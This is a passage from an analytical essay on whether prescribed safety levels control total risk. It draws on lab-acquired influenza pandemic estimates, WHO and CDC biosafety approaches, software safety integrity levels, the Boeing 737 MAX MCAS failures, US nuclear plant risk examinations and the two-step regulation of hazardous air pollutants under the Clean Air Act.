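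Gryphon divided the path to a pandemic into three steps: a worker becomes infected, the infection causes a local outbreak, and the outbreak spreads around the world. Gryphon considered the epidemiological evidence good enough to model the last two steps. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* (Klotz, 2015), a critique of the draft version, gives Gryphon's estimates for seasonal influenza. About 2 per cent of infections would cause a local outbreak, and 20 per cent of those outbreaks would become pandemics, so about one infection in 250 would lead to a pandemic.

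It had much less evidence for the first one. Most routes to an infection require a human error, and people fail more often than equipment. In one scenario, Gryphon estimated that someone was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet the only human error measurements it found from biological workplaces were for animal bites. For everything else, the team borrowed error rates from similar tasks in other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power.

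The draft did include a rough absolute estimate. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years, but assumed that three had gone unnoticed. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is 0.0015 per laboratory per year. Multiplying by 100 laboratories and by 1/250 gives 0.0006 pandemics a year, or one in about 1,700 years. Gryphon published a range of one in 750 to 5,000 years.

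The guess of three infections happens to give the same figure as the 3/t limit for a failure-free test, but that limit holds only if somebody would have noticed any infection. Klotz objects that many influenza infections cause no symptoms, and that a worker who fell ill would probably blame an infection caught outside the laboratory. He doubts that there were no infections, and thinks three is probably too low. He also argues that an infected worker could start a pandemic without the separate local outbreak in Gryphon's model, which would make the probability about 50 times higher.

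Klotz wanted a ban on research with live bird flu viruses altered to spread through the air between mammals, and he used Gryphon's figures to estimate the expected deaths from such work. He assumed that stricter containment would cut the infection rate to 3 per cent of the rate for seasonal influenza, and that a pandemic would kill about 90 million people. He calculated about 16 deaths per laboratory per year, or 820 with his correction. Both figures depend on the guess about unnoticed infections and on an unknown death rate for the altered virus.

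The relative estimates are more useful, because much of the uncertainty about human error cancels out when the same staff do similar work on two strains. In one of Casagrande's examples, researchers alter a seasonal influenza virus so that people's existing immunity no longer recognises it. The virus becomes two to three times as likely to escape local control and might cause ten times as many deaths, making the risk 20 to 30 times as high. This is a good reason for stricter safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the experiment is acceptable. Gryphon found no agreed limit on the risk from unmodified viruses or from work at any containment level.

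Without such a limit, Gryphon at first compared modified viruses with the 1918 pandemic strain. After it accounted for the partial immunity people had gained from the 2009 pandemic, the 1957 strain became the most dangerous unmodified pandemic virus. Casagrande called any choice of benchmark strain arbitrary. He and Ritterson would prefer to define each biosafety level by the maximum risk of the experiments it allows. That would turn the levels into limits on outcomes, but it would first require the missing accident data.

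Researchers have begun to collect some of that data. *Rate of Errors During Routine Biological Manipulations* (Kim, Wyneken and colleagues, 2024), which Ritterson and Casagrande co-wrote, describes the first large study of human reliability in life-science laboratories. The study included blinded experiments in clinical laboratories in Brazil, Jordan and Tunisia. Garbuglia and colleagues also cite experiments with fluorescent tracers in which operators made between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 pipetting steps, depending partly on their experience. An analyst would still need to know how many of these errors expose someone, and how many exposures cause an infection.

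### WHO's move away from fixed levels

WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition*, published in 2020, no longer organises containment around four fixed levels. According to the *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* by ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, every laboratory must now meet a set of core requirements. If a risk assessment shows that these are not enough, the laboratory adds heightened control measures or, for the most dangerous work, maximum containment measures. The assessment has five steps: gathering information, evaluating the risks, developing a strategy to control them, selecting and applying measures, and reviewing the result.

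WHO's main argument is that the usual practice of matching each risk group to a biosafety level wastes limited resources. A district hospital that only runs PCR tests on a dangerous pathogen may not need the same kind of building as a laboratory that grows it, and could spend the money on training and maintenance instead. This argument has some support, since most recorded incidents involve human error, which better ventilation does little to prevent.

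WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so the assessor has to judge a probability that Gryphon could not estimate with a specialist team and eight months of work. Two laboratories may reach different answers about the same experiment, and an inspector will find it harder to show that an assessment is wrong than that a door is missing. Assessing risk this way also requires expertise that many places lack. Garbuglia and colleagues report that 32 of the 34 African countries with at least one BSL-3 laboratory have no biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training. They want more uniform requirements and an independent international body to audit laboratories.

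WHO's approach resembles the management-based regulation of meat processors. It suits laboratories because their work varies, but it depends on someone competent checking the assessments. Fixed levels require less local judgement, although they aren't based on better accident data. CDC keeps the four levels but makes risk assessment of each protocol the core principle of its manual, on the grounds that no single document can cover every combination of risks and safeguards.

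### The number of laboratories

Under either system, the requirements apply to each laboratory separately. A country can open ten more BSL-4 laboratories without breaking any rule in the manuals. The existing ones do not have to become safer to make room, as they would if each laboratory were assigned a share of a fixed total risk.

The number of BSL-4 laboratories has been growing. There were 38 in 2010 and 2011. King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens* (2023) reports that the number operating, under construction or planned rose from 59 in 2021 to 69 in 2023. Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* (2023) reports that 51 already existed. About three-quarters of those in operation are in cities, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023).

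Other counts differ widely. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a WHO figure of 43 BSL-4 laboratories and a study by Muluneh and colleagues that identified 110 in 34 countries. Differences in what each source includes may explain part of the gap, but there is no comprehensive international registry to check them against. The number of BSL-3 laboratories is even less certain. Muluneh and colleagues counted 3,515 in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States. *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, from CSET at Georgetown University, traced these laboratories through scientific papers because its researchers found no comprehensive list.

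## Does meeting a prescribed level deliver the safety it stands for?

An inspector can confirm that a laboratory has the equipment for BSL-3, or that a developer has completed the checks for SIL 3. Any conclusion about risk also requires a claim that links the level to safety. The weakest such claim is that the required practices make harm less likely. A much stronger one is that they achieve a particular failure rate, such as fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for SIL 3. People also often assume that all sources at the same level carry about the same risk.

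These claims need separate evidence. Practices could halve a risk and still leave it far above the intended rate, and two sources could both be below that rate but differ a thousandfold. These distinctions matter to a regulator who wants to use levels in place of risk shares. If a level guaranteed a maximum rate, the regulator could multiply that rate by the number of sources to get an upper limit on the total. If sources at the same level were only known to be equally risky, the regulator would still know that twice as many of them meant twice the risk. If the practices only reduce risk by some unknown amount, neither calculation is possible. Biosafety accident records are too incomplete to test the claims well, but there is better evidence for software, aircraft and nuclear plants.

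### Do the practices reduce risk?

Developers can count the mistakes their checks remove. In *SILs and Software*, Bishop (2005) describes a safety-related program of 200,000 lines whose developers followed a SIL 1 process. They found 800 mistakes, 25 of them dangerous. Bishop estimated from the trend in discoveries that 20 to 40 remained when the program entered operational testing, including one or two dangerous ones. If that estimate is right, the checks removed at least 95 per cent of the mistakes.

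Some development methods leave fewer mistakes than others. Ladkin (2005) says in *Taking Software Seriously* that good practice leaves less than one mistake per 1,000 lines of delivered code. Praxis High Integrity Systems measured 0.22 per 1,000 lines in a system that helps helicopters land on ships, and 0.04 in a smart card security project. Ladkin says that mathematically rigorous development eliminates whole classes of error, but that nobody has reliably shown that following a general model of good process leads to better software. These figures don't come from a controlled experiment, so Praxis may have had better programmers or easier problems. The counts also depend on how hard people looked for mistakes.

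As far as the public record shows, investigators have not attributed any fatal airliner crash to certified software that departed from its written requirements. If certified software had flown a billion hours without causing such a crash, then by the 3/t rule the rate of these crashes would be below 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, a much stronger result than any test before release could give. But that figure would pool many different programs, and crews and backup systems prevent some software failures from becoming crashes. No comparable fleet flies with uncertified software, so nobody can tell how much of the record is due to assurance levels.

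Some software failures have come close to causing a catastrophe. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth pitched up without a command and lost much of its speed. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that a software mistake had allowed a navigation unit to use readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 off Western Australia suddenly pitched down twice, injuring more than 100 people, because its flight control software mishandled brief false spikes in the readings from one unit. The bureau knew of no other such case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. One event in that time gives a 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, far above 10⁻⁹ per hour.

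Careful programming gives little protection when the requirements are wrong. In September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway with a tailwind. Its ground spoilers and reverse thrust stayed off for several seconds because one main landing gear was not yet carrying enough weight and the wheels were not spinning fast enough. The aircraft ran off the runway and two people died. The braking logic had worked as its designers specified, but they had not allowed for that kind of landing. Investigators also criticised the crew's decisions.

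### The Boeing 737 MAX

A manufacturer can also make a mistake earlier, when it judges how severe a failure would be. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX partly so that the plane would handle like earlier 737s. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It used only one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crews lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

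The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed Boeing's safety assessment in September 2019. Boeing had classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so this classification allowed one faulty sensor to trigger the function. Software for a major condition also usually has to meet only Level C.

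Boeing chose the classification assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the unwanted movement. It tested this assumption in a simulator by activating MCAS, but did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the activation in service. On the accident flights, that failure also set off a stall warning and alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings, and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

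The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. It also reported that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS. During development, Boeing had increased the largest tail movement MCAS could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

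In September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator in 2012, and had described the result as catastrophic. It also reported that, after the first crash, the FAA had estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody corrected the problem. Under the FAA's verbal standard, a catastrophic condition should not occur even once in a fleet's lifetime.

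MCAS followed its requirements, so a more rigorous check of the code against them would probably not have prevented the crashes. Classifying the hazard as catastrophic would have ruled out relying on one sensor. Boeing's redesigned version compares two sensors and normally activates only once per event.

Severity is usually easier to judge than frequency, but the severity of an MCAS failure depended on how quickly surprised pilots would understand what was happening. The severity classification therefore included an uncertain judgement about how often people make mistakes, and the error in that judgement affected everything based on the classification.

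### Does compliance achieve the stated rate?

IEC 61508 puts failure rates and development techniques under the same SIL, so people may infer one from the other. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) calls it "unjustifiable" to infer that applying the techniques for a level assures its failure rate. Redmill quotes a version of the argument that Hamilton and Rees had warned against: a certain SIL was required, the developer followed the process for that SIL, and therefore the system has that SIL. The developer can properly claim only to have followed the process and produced the evidence it calls for.

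Bishop also finds no technical basis for linking the recommended techniques to the rates. He suggests a way to supply one, using a limit on the failures that remain after testing. Suppose a program contains a dangerous mistake that causes failures at a rate of φ per hour, and developers correct it the first time it does so. The probability that the mistake is still there after T hours of testing is e^(−φT), so its expected contribution to the later failure rate is

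φ × e^(−φT)

A mistake that causes frequent failures will probably have shown up in testing, while one that causes very rare failures adds little to the rate. The worst case is in between, at φ = 1/T, where the contribution is 1/(eT). For N mistakes, the expected failure rate λ therefore satisfies

λ ≤ N / (eT)

where e is about 2.718. With 10,000 hours of testing, the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour allows N to be no more than 0.27. A program can't contain 0.27 of a mistake, but it can have a 27 per cent chance of containing one. Bishop uses this to convert each SIL into a required probability that the software has no dangerous mistakes:

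| SIL | Highest dangerous failure rate per hour | Highest expected number of dangerous mistakes | Required probability of having none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.27 | 73 per cent |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.027 | 97.3 per cent |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0027 | 99.73 per cent |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.00027 | 99.97 per cent |

Moving up a level requires ten times fewer dangerous mistakes, so going from SIL 1 to SIL 4 requires a thousand times fewer. In the figures Ladkin collected, the best Praxis result was about 25 times better than the one mistake per 1,000 lines that marks good practice, which suggests how hard a thousandfold reduction would be. The comparison is rough because the counts include harmless mistakes and come from unrelated projects, but the gap is large.

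Bishop applied the formula to the 200,000-line program. Assuming one or two dangerous mistakes remained after 1,060 hours of final testing, it gave an average of at least 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours. Although the software had followed a SIL 1 process, its worst-case predicted failure rate was 35 to 70 times the SIL 1 limit. The system was still acceptable because other safeguards limited the effects of a dangerous failure.

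The prediction is a worst case, and the program did better in use. It ran for 3,000 hours with no dangerous failure, and its failures of all kinds were about 430 hours apart on average, against a predicted 72 to 144 hours. Bishop cites empirical arguments that the true failure rate is at most about ten times lower than the formula gives. Even a tenfold improvement would leave this program short of SIL 1. This is one project, but he describes its data as fairly typical of SIL 1 developments.

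Ladkin (2013), in *IEC 61508 Weaknesses and Anomalies*, objects to grading software techniques by SIL at all. He argues that even the best current methods can show only the SIL 1 rate for most software, and that claiming a higher level would require showing that the software is perfect, which is feasible only for simple programs. He also argues that the methods known to produce good software are best practice at every level, so tables that reserve some of them for the higher SILs are misleading. Bishop's calculation partly answers this objection, because a lower target rate requires fewer mistakes and therefore more effort to find them. But Bishop accepts that it is hard to say how much the extra techniques achieve, and Ladkin accepts that developers need some indication of how critical each component is.

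### The argument from perfection

Bertolino and Strigini noticed that the people they knew who built or approved life-critical software did not think of an extra check as lowering a failure rate. They thought of it as raising the chance that the software had no dangerous defects, which is also how Rushby explains aviation's levels. Over a lifetime of T uses, the formula behind his explanation becomes

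P(any failure in T uses) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(any failure in T uses, if imperfect)

A program that fails with probability θ on each independent use has a probability of 1 − (1 − θ)^T of failing at least once in T uses.

The table uses three of Bertolino and Strigini's examples. It assumes that an imperfect program fails once in ten million uses and that an assessor is 90 per cent sure the program is perfect.

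| System | Uses over the lifetime | Chance of any failure if imperfect | Chance of any failure with 90 per cent confidence in perfection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear shutdown system, 2 demands a year for 30 years | 60 | 0.0006 per cent | 0.00006 per cent |
| Flight-critical system, 400 aircraft making 300 flights a year for 30 years | 3.6 million | 30 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Critical system in a million cars making 300 trips a year for 10 years | 3 billion | Almost 100 per cent | 10 per cent |

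The argument isn't needed for the shutdown system, because modest reliability is enough for 60 demands. For the aircraft, even a demonstrated failure rate of one in ten million would leave a 30 per cent chance of a failure somewhere in the fleet. If we are 90 per cent confident that the program is perfect, that chance is at most 10 per cent, however often the aircraft fly and however badly the program behaves if it is imperfect.

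This is useful to someone who wants a type of aircraft to complete its service life without a failure, but less useful to a regulator who has a limit on the expected number of accidents. In the car example, an imperfect program would fail about 300 times over the fleet's lifetime, so a 10 per cent chance of imperfection still means about 30 expected failures. A regulator responsible for many car models could not ignore the second factor, because some models would probably be imperfect.

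A claim that a program is perfect also doesn't indicate how bad the program might be if the claim is wrong. Bertolino and Strigini mention the first Space Shuttle software, which was delivered with a mistake that had more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a synchronisation error at start-up. They also mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. One realistic test would have exposed this defect. They therefore recommend testing even when it can't continue long enough to demonstrate the required failure rate.

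The main difficulty is estimating the probability of perfection. Bertolino and Strigini consider a figure above 90 per cent plausible for a program of a few lines, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, if developers have put great effort into checking it. It may also be plausible for a larger program if the claim covers only a narrow kind of failure and there is a proof that it cannot occur. For most software, an assessor would have to rely on the track record of the development process, and nobody collects statistics on how many programs produced by a process turned out to have no defects.

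Passing tests without a failure can raise the probability that a program is perfect, but the size of the increase depends on how often the assessor expects an imperfect program to fail. Suppose an assessor begins with an even chance that a program is perfect, and the program then passes 999 independent tests. If the assessor had considered every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely for an imperfect program, the chance of such a program passing them all would have been only 1 in 1,000. The probability of perfection therefore rises from 50 to 99.9 per cent. If the assessor had instead expected an imperfect program to fail once in a million uses, it would almost certainly have passed too, and the probability rises only to about 50.02 per cent. As in Littlewood and Strigini's example, the result depends mainly on the prior belief.

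A perfect program must also have correct requirements, so MCAS would not have been perfect even if it had been proved to match its specification. The argument therefore still depends on judgement about how likely a program is to be perfect, how imperfect programs behave, and whether the requirements are sound.

### Do sources at the same level carry equal risk?

Even if developers apply the same techniques equally well, larger programs tend to contain more mistakes. Bishop points out that a process leaving three mistakes per 1,000 lines would leave about 3,000 in a million-line program. If the 200,000-line program had been only 10,000 lines long, he would expect the same process to leave about 0.05 dangerous mistakes instead of one or two. The shorter program would meet the numerical target for SIL 1, which the longer one misses by a wide margin.

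American nuclear power plants offer a practical test, because engineers calculated the risks of plants that the regulator had already licensed by other means. The original rules were mainly *deterministic*. A designer had to show that the plant could survive a fixed set of accidents, such as a break in a large cooling pipe, even if a safety component also failed. The rules required backup cooling and emergency power but set no limit on the frequency of severe accidents.

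In November 1988, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked every nuclear plant operator to carry out an Individual Plant Examination (IPE). Its purposes included finding the most likely severe accidents, estimating their probability and, if necessary, changing the plant to reduce it (Taylor, 1996, *Status of the IPE and IPEEE Programs*, an NRC staff paper). The main result was the *core damage frequency*, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the fuel. Analysts calculated it by identifying events that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, and combining their frequencies with the probabilities that equipment and staff would fail to stop the accident.

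The NRC received 75 examinations covering 108 reactors. The 1996 draft of NRC's *Individual Plant Examination Program* gives the results for 21 boiling-water reactors with broadly similar designs. Their average core damage frequency was 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or once in 50,000 reactor-years, but individual estimates ranged from 9 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁵, a nearly 900-fold spread. Without a few outliers, the spread was about tenfold.

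In *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*, Camp, Dingman and colleagues attributed much of the variation across all the plants to differences in support systems, such as electrical power, cooling water, ventilation and compressed air. If a plant's emergency pumps all depend on the same cooling water, one failure can disable them all. The deterministic rules required backups but did not make these dependencies the same at every plant. The rest of the variation came from modelling assumptions and data, including estimates of human error.

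The table gives examples from Taylor and the NRC draft.

| Part of the analysis | Difference between plants | Difference between calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of all mains and emergency power | Two to four emergency diesel generators per reactor; batteries that last 2 hours at Brunswick and 14 at Pilgrim | Analysts at Susquehanna left out failures of several diesel generators from a common cause |
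| Removal of heat after shutdown | Different cooling systems and shared dependencies | Analysts at Dresden gave no credit for several systems that other plants counted |
| Pipe breaks | Two valves must open in each emergency spray line at Big Rock Point, compared with one at most plants | Analysts at Big Rock Point ignored possible repairs, although staff might have had days to make them |

The physical differences between plants are enough to reject the idea that they carry equal risk. Plants whose batteries lasted more than four hours had significantly lower estimated risk from power-loss accidents than plants with shorter-lived batteries, because staff had more time to restore power. But the 900-fold range in estimates doesn't measure how much the plants differed, because the estimates also depend on what each analysis left out. Omitting common causes of failure makes a plant look safer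 than it is, and ignoring repairs makes it look more dangerous.

### What the nuclear estimates leave uncertain

Human error is one of the weaker inputs to risk estimates. At many boiling-water reactors, operators may have to lower the reactor's pressure by hand so that low-pressure pumps can add water. Camp and colleagues compared different analysts' estimates of the probability that operators would fail to do this. Even in the middle of the range, the estimates differed by a factor of about 30 to 100. Some of the variation was reasonable, since operators might have minutes in one accident and hours in another. Other differences came from the method of analysis, and many of the companies running the plants had not done high-quality work on human error.

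Even if the estimates had agreed, they could have been wrong. Camp and colleagues explain that an analyst who assumes a plant is average will get a result close to everyone else's, whether or not it is right for that plant. In its reviews, the NRC staff checked only whether each method could identify weaknesses and whether its results were reasonable given the plant's design and history. By March 1996, the staff had completed 45 reviews and concluded that 42 of the examinations met the purpose of the request. They had not reached that conclusion for Dresden, Quad Cities or Zion.

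Operating experience can't provide much of a check either. By the 3/t rule, confirming an average of 2 × 10⁻⁵ core damage events per reactor-year would take 150,000 reactor-years without one, or 1,500 years for a fleet of 100 reactors.

The examinations covered only accidents that began inside the plant while it was running at full power. The NRC examined earthquakes, fires, high winds and external floods in a separate programme, described in *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program*. In an earlier study of five plants, NRC staff advised caution with any core damage frequency below 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, because events missing from the analysis could matter more than those in it. The lowest estimate in the boiling-water group is less than a hundredth of that figure.

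The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called plant risk calculations of this kind overly optimistic. It objected that they ignored used fuel stored in pools, and that the NRC required the calculations without setting minimum standards for them. The United States now has a technical standard and a peer review system for risk analysis used in regulation.

Large unexplained differences in estimated risk remain between countries. In *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared 11 Japanese pressurised-water reactors with 26 American ones of the same generation and broadly similar safety design. They report that the Japanese core damage frequencies were about ten times lower on average, although the individual values they list give a ratio closer to seven. Some of these older Japanese reactors had lower estimates than certain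 new American designs.

Narukawa and colleagues considered explanations in both the plants and the calculations. Japanese operators added emergency equipment after the Fukushima accident of 2011, but an earlier assessment found only about a twofold reduction from one of the main additions, a specialised backup facility. For some components, Japanese analysts used failure rates up to ten times lower than those used in the United States. The researchers did not recalculate the results with common data, so they could not tell how much each factor contributed. They conclude that a low core damage frequency is not a direct measure of a plant's safety, because it also depends on the data, the assumptions and the equipment that analysts choose to count. If a regulator gave every reactor the same numerical share, differences between countries' calculation methods would therefore affect the comparison,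 as well as differences between the reactors.

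## Who controls the total when each source only has to follow a rule?

Suppose a safety rule works as intended and leaves every chemical plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident each year. A country with ten plants can expect an accident about once every 1,000 years. If companies build 990 more plants, the country can expect one about every ten years, even though every plant still complies.

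The risk that remains once the required safeguards are in place is the *residual risk*. If n sources each have a residual risk of r per year, they will have nr accidents a year on average. If the accidents are independent, the probability of at least one in a year is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≈ nr, as long as nr is small

| Number of plants, each with r = 1 in 10,000 | Average accidents per year | Probability of at least one in a year |
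|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 per cent |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5 per cent |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63 per cent |

To keep the total constant, each plant's risk has to fall by the same factor as the number of plants rises. If a stricter rule halves each plant's risk while the number of plants triples, the total still goes up by half. Risk differs between real sources, as the American nuclear plant examinations found, so the total is the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, which also rises with every source added.

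A regulator can limit the number of sources or keep tightening the rule. It can also work in two steps, first requiring safeguards without estimating the risk, then later estimating the risk that remains and tightening the requirements if it is too high. The risk is often easier to estimate by then because the sources are running and people can measure what they release. Any scheme that begins with required safeguards, including one for AI models, could add this second step if somebody can estimate the remaining risk. American law on toxic air pollution has worked in two steps since 1990, after an attempt to start with the risk.

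### A health-based law that reached seven pollutants

Hazardous air pollutants are substances such as benzene and mercury that can cause cancer, birth defects and other serious illness, mostly near where they are released. In 1970, Congress told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list them and set a limit for each that protected public health with "an ample margin of safety". The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) explains that EPA had to assess a pollutant's risk before setting its limit. The agency could not find a risk-free concentration for some carcinogens, so it was hard to say what an ample margin would be.

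By 1990, EPA had listed only eight pollutants: beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, asbestos, benzene, radionuclides, arsenic and coke oven emissions. It had finished standards for all but the last, averaging about one every three years.

Congress then reversed the order by listing 189 pollutants itself and telling EPA to regulate one industry at a time, starting from what the cleanest plants already achieved. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act, as published on the federal site govinfo, defines a *major source* as a site that could emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons a year of several combined. Smaller sites, such as petrol stations and many dry cleaners, are *area sources*.

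For major sources, EPA must set a minimum standard, called the floor. In an industry with at least 30 existing plants, the floor is the average emission level of the best-performing 12 per cent. In a smaller industry, it is the average of the best five. A new plant must match the best similar plant. Suppose an industry has 100 existing plants and the best 12 emit an average of 3 grams of a pollutant per tonne of product. The other 88 must come down to 3 grams, whatever it costs them. EPA then considers whether a stricter limit is achievable, and at this stage it takes cost into account.

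The result is normally an outcome limit, since each plant can choose how to stay below 3 grams. But the calculation doesn't include health. The floor depends on how clean the industry's best plants are, so it is lenient if even those plants are dirty and may be stricter than health requires if they are very clean. Area sources can have a weaker standard with no floor, based on generally available technology or good management practices.

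EPA set standards much faster under this approach. It has issued them for well over 100 categories of source since 1990, compared with seven pollutants in the previous 20 years. These counts don't measure how much illness the standards prevented, but under the earlier law most toxic pollutants had no national limit of this kind.

### When practices may replace a limit

Some emissions never pass through a chimney where an inspector could measure them. A coke oven, which bakes coal to make fuel for steelmaking, leaks through its doors and lids. In 1990, Congress set limits that inspectors could check by counting leaks. No more than 8 per cent of an existing plant's doors and 1 per cent of its lids could leak. Congress also told EPA to write rules on working practices, such as cleaning the doors.

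Section 112(h) covers such cases generally. It lets EPA prescribe a design, equipment, a work practice or a way of operating only if it is "not feasible" to set or enforce an emission limit. A limit counts as not feasible only if the pollutant cannot pass through equipment built to capture or release it, if using such equipment would break another law, or if measuring the emissions is impracticable for technological and economic reasons.

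Under the section, a design-based requirement is also second best to an emission limit. EPA must let a plant use another method if the plant proves that the method reduces emissions at least as much. If EPA prescribes equipment, it must also require the plant to operate and maintain that equipment properly. Whenever an emission limit becomes feasible, EPA must write the standard as a limit. Aviation's assurance levels and the biosafety levels carry no comparable duty to switch to a measured limit once measurement becomes possible.

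A federal appeals court enforced the "not feasible" condition in 2007 in *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (reproduced on FindLaw). The case concerned more than 500 brick kilns and more than 50 ceramics kilns, which together emitted over 6,440 tons of hazardous pollutants a year. For existing ceramics kilns and some types of new ones, EPA had required clean-burning fuels instead of setting an emission limit, explaining that it did not have the data to calculate one.

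The judges rejected this because EPA had never found that measuring the emissions was impracticable, only that it had no measurements. If missing data were enough to justify replacing a numerical limit with required practices, a regulator could avoid setting a limit by not collecting data. The requirement also would not have reduced emissions, because the kilns already burned clean fuels.

The court also struck down the standards for brick kilns. Manufacturers had complained that they could not fit the best control equipment to every kiln, so EPA had based its limit for large existing kilns on the second-best equipment. The judges held that the floor must reflect what the best plants achieve, even if others cannot match it. Judge Williams agreed but found it odd that the floor, which ignores cost, can require more of a particular plant than the later stage, where EPA must consider cost. He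 suggested that EPA could avoid some of these cases by dividing industries into smaller groups of similar plants.

### The check on remaining risk

The second step returns to health risk. EPA's *Risk and Technology Review of the National Emissions Standards for Hazardous Air* explains that within eight years of setting the technology standards for an industry, the agency must assess the remaining health risk and decide whether the standards leave an ample margin of safety. For pollutants that may cause cancer, Congress also requires EPA to set a further standard if the person most exposed to emissions from a source in that industry would still have an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more.

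EPA follows an approach it adopted for benzene in 1989. According to the Congressional Research Service, EPA must eliminate risks above 100 in a million, does not have to address those below one in a million, and has discretion in between. After reaching a level it considers safe, it decides whether an ample margin of safety requires further reductions, and it may then consider cost and technical feasibility.

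The trigger applies to each source separately and depends on the risk to the most exposed person, not on how many people are exposed or how many plants there are. Suppose an industry has 200 plants, each with 50,000 neighbours whose lifetime risk is just under the trigger of one in a million. The plants would cause nearly ten cancers among these ten million people. Twice as many such plants, each with its own neighbours, would cause nearly 20, but no neighbour's risk would reach the trigger. A family living near five plants from different industries could also have a combined risk of almost five in a million, even though the risk from each plant was below one in a million.

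Other parts of section 112 do look beyond the individual source:

| Provision | What EPA has to consider | Treatment of combined effects |
|---|---|---|
| Technology standard for major sources | Emissions of the best plants in the industry | None |
| One-in-a-million trigger | Cancer risk to the person most exposed to a source | None |
| Removing a category of area sources from the list because its cancer risk is low | Cancer risk to the person most exposed to a group of these sources | Counts the group together |
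| Coverage of area sources | The 30 pollutants from these sources that most threaten health in cities | Standards must apply to sources of 90 per cent of the emissions, but the total has no cap |
| Urban strategy | Cancer cases caused by hazardous pollutants from all stationary sources | Requires a cut of at least 75 per cent |

Only the last provision sets a target for the total harm, so it accounts for growth in the number of sources. If the number of identical sources doubled, each would have to cause 87.5 per cent fewer cancers, instead of 75 per cent, to meet the target. Congress told EPA to produce a strategy for meeting the target but did not divide it among industries or plants. It allowed the agency to count reductions under any federal or state law, and required monitoring and modelling to demonstrate progress.

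EPA published the strategy in 1999. *National Air Toxics Program* (Johnson, Chappell and colleagues, 2014) explains that the agency decided it had to address people's combined exposure from factories, small businesses and vehicles. The report was the second of two that Congress had requested and came out almost 12 years after its November 2002 deadline.

EPA's *The Second Integrated Urban Air Toxics Report to Congress* (2014) credits the agency's rules with removing an estimated 1.5 million tons of toxic pollutants a year from stationary sources, and reports a 66 per cent reduction in benzene. These figures do not show whether cancer cases fell by the targeted 75 per cent, because a ton of one pollutant can be far more harmful than a ton of another, and part of the benzene in city air comes from petrol. GAO's *Clean Air Act*, a 2006 review by Congress's audit office, found that EPA had no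 reliable data on how much its regulations had reduced risk and lacked the data needed to assess benefits such as fewer cancers. Without such data, an aggregate target is of limited use because nobody can tell whether the country has met it.

### How the reviews have gone

EPA finished its first residual-risk review, for coke ovens, in April 2005 and has since completed reviews for dozens of industries, many of them late. As of 1 November 2021, 93 reviews of risk, technology or both were overdue, almost half of them by more than five years, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk* (2022). A two-step system lets sources operate before anyone has assessed the remaining risk, so each late review extends the time people may be exposed to more risk than the law is meant to allow.

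For most of the programme's history, EPA also interpreted the law as requiring only one risk review for each set of technology standards. In a separate technology review, repeated at least every eight years, EPA considers whether better equipment or practices have become available. In 2020, it reviewed lime plants, tyre factories and taconite iron ore processing for both risk and technology. It reviewed the same three industries again in 2024, but only for technology.

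Ethylene oxide shows how a single check can go wrong. Companies use this carcinogenic gas to sterilise medical equipment that heat or moisture would damage. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) recounts that the agency set technology standards for commercial sterilisers in 1994 and completed the risk review in 2006, four years after the eight-year deadline. The agency concluded that the standards protected health with an ample margin. In 2016, its scientists published a new assessment of the gas's toxicity, and in 2024 the agency used it in a second risk review and imposed tighter limits.

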